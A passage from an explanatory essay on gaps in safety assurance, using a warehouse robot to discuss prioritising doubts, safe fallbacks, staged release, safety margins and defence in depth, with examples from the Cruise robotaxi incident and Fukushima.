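The manufacturer could also make a weaker claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes a strong claim held with less confidence from a weaker claim held with more. The manufacturer might claim only that a collision in the yard at creeping speed won't cause serious injury. This claim needs fewer assumptions about the camera but new ones about people, such as that a cyclist who hits the robot won't fall under a lorry.

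### Matching effort to risk

The manufacturer can't pursue every doubt. Hawkins and colleagues test deficits for counter-evidence and sensitivity, and the same two tests help to decide which doubts to deal with first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also considers how much work a doubt would take to resolve. By these standards, the doubt about steam comes first, and the one about the kneeling worker should follow soon because the trial takes so little work.

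Bloomfield and Rushby warn that small doubts can add up. They call a doubt significant if it exceeds the acceptable risk by itself, minor if it doesn't but many like it might, and negligible if even many like it wouldn't matter. Minor doubts are manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the limit. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code may be acceptable when a hundred are not. A factory could sort its known deficits this way, but not its unknown ones. For those, it has to divide its effort between further searches and general protection such as the scanner. Once new kinds of search stop finding gaps, general protection is usually the better use of that effort.

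### Safe fallback

A fallback is a state that a system enters when it can't continue safely. For the robot, this means stopping, which it can do after any doubtful reading without identifying the cause. The fallback reduces the need for a complete list of assumptions, but it doesn't help with problems that fail to trigger it, such as a worker who is invisible to every sensor.

The fallback also has to be safe in the situation where the system uses it. A robot that stops in the hall may block a fire exit, and one that stops in the yard may be in the path of a reversing lorry. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, but here it depended on nobody being under the car.

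The manufacturer should therefore search for missing assumptions about the fallback too. This is normally easier than the original search, because stopping and staying put involves far fewer steps than finding a safe path through a crowd.

### Staged release

A manufacturer can also limit the harm from an unknown gap by supplying only a few halls at first. Suppose a gap makes the robot fail to detect a worker once in every 100,000 crossings. In one hall with 1,000 crossings a day, this would happen about once every 100 days. If the manufacturer supplied 40 such halls at once, it would happen every two or three days, and several people might be hurt before engineers found the cause.

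But a small release reveals gaps more slowly. After a month in one hall, there is only about a 26 percent chance that this gap has caused a miss. For a 95 percent chance, the manufacturer would have to wait about 300 days. It can learn faster by counting close calls as well as misses, and by choosing a first hall with a wide range of conditions instead of the cleanest one.

Staged release assumes that problems will show up in the early stages, that somebody will notice them and that the manufacturer will be willing to stop. Early stages that run in spring won't reveal problems caused by the July heat. A successful year in the hall is also weak evidence of safety in the yard, so the manufacturer should treat the move outdoors as a new system in a new environment and begin again with one robot, a low speed and a person walking beside it. That safeguard also rests on assumptions, including that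 the person will pay attention, which Uber's operator did not.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear power

Nuclear risk analysts start with a list of events that could lead to an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of electrical power, and calculate how often each might damage the reactor core. They call doubt about what the analysis leaves out "completeness uncertainty". Some omissions are deliberate, such as fires or accidents while the reactor is shut down for refuelling. Analysts can estimate the effect of these or restrict the decision to what the analysis covers. Other omissions are things nobody has thought of, so analysts can't calculate their effect.

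The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore considers more than the calculated risk when a plant's owner uses a risk analysis to justify a change. It also considers whether the plant keeps enough safety margin and defence in depth, and expects the owner to monitor the effects.

A safety margin is the difference between what a system has and what it needs. The robot has a metre to spare when it stops for a worker who is standing still. That metre covers anything that slightly shortens the range or lengthens the stopping distance, whether or not it is on the list. Relying on the margin assumes that unknown effects are small. Steam that reduces the range to 2.5 metres uses up half of the margin, but no margin helps if the camera can't see the worker at all.

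Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that each can prevent harm if the others fail. It deals with large effects as well as small ones, but it assumes that one cause won't defeat several layers together. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off external power, and the emergency generators started as planned. The tsunami that followed disabled almost all of them, and three reactors melted down. The generators were backups for one another, but most depended on equipment that the same wave could flood.

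The robot has a similar weakness, because its camera, laser scanner and bumper all rely on the same brakes and the same dry floor. A solid barrier between the robot's lane and the walkway would remove this weakness, but a fourth sensor wouldn't.
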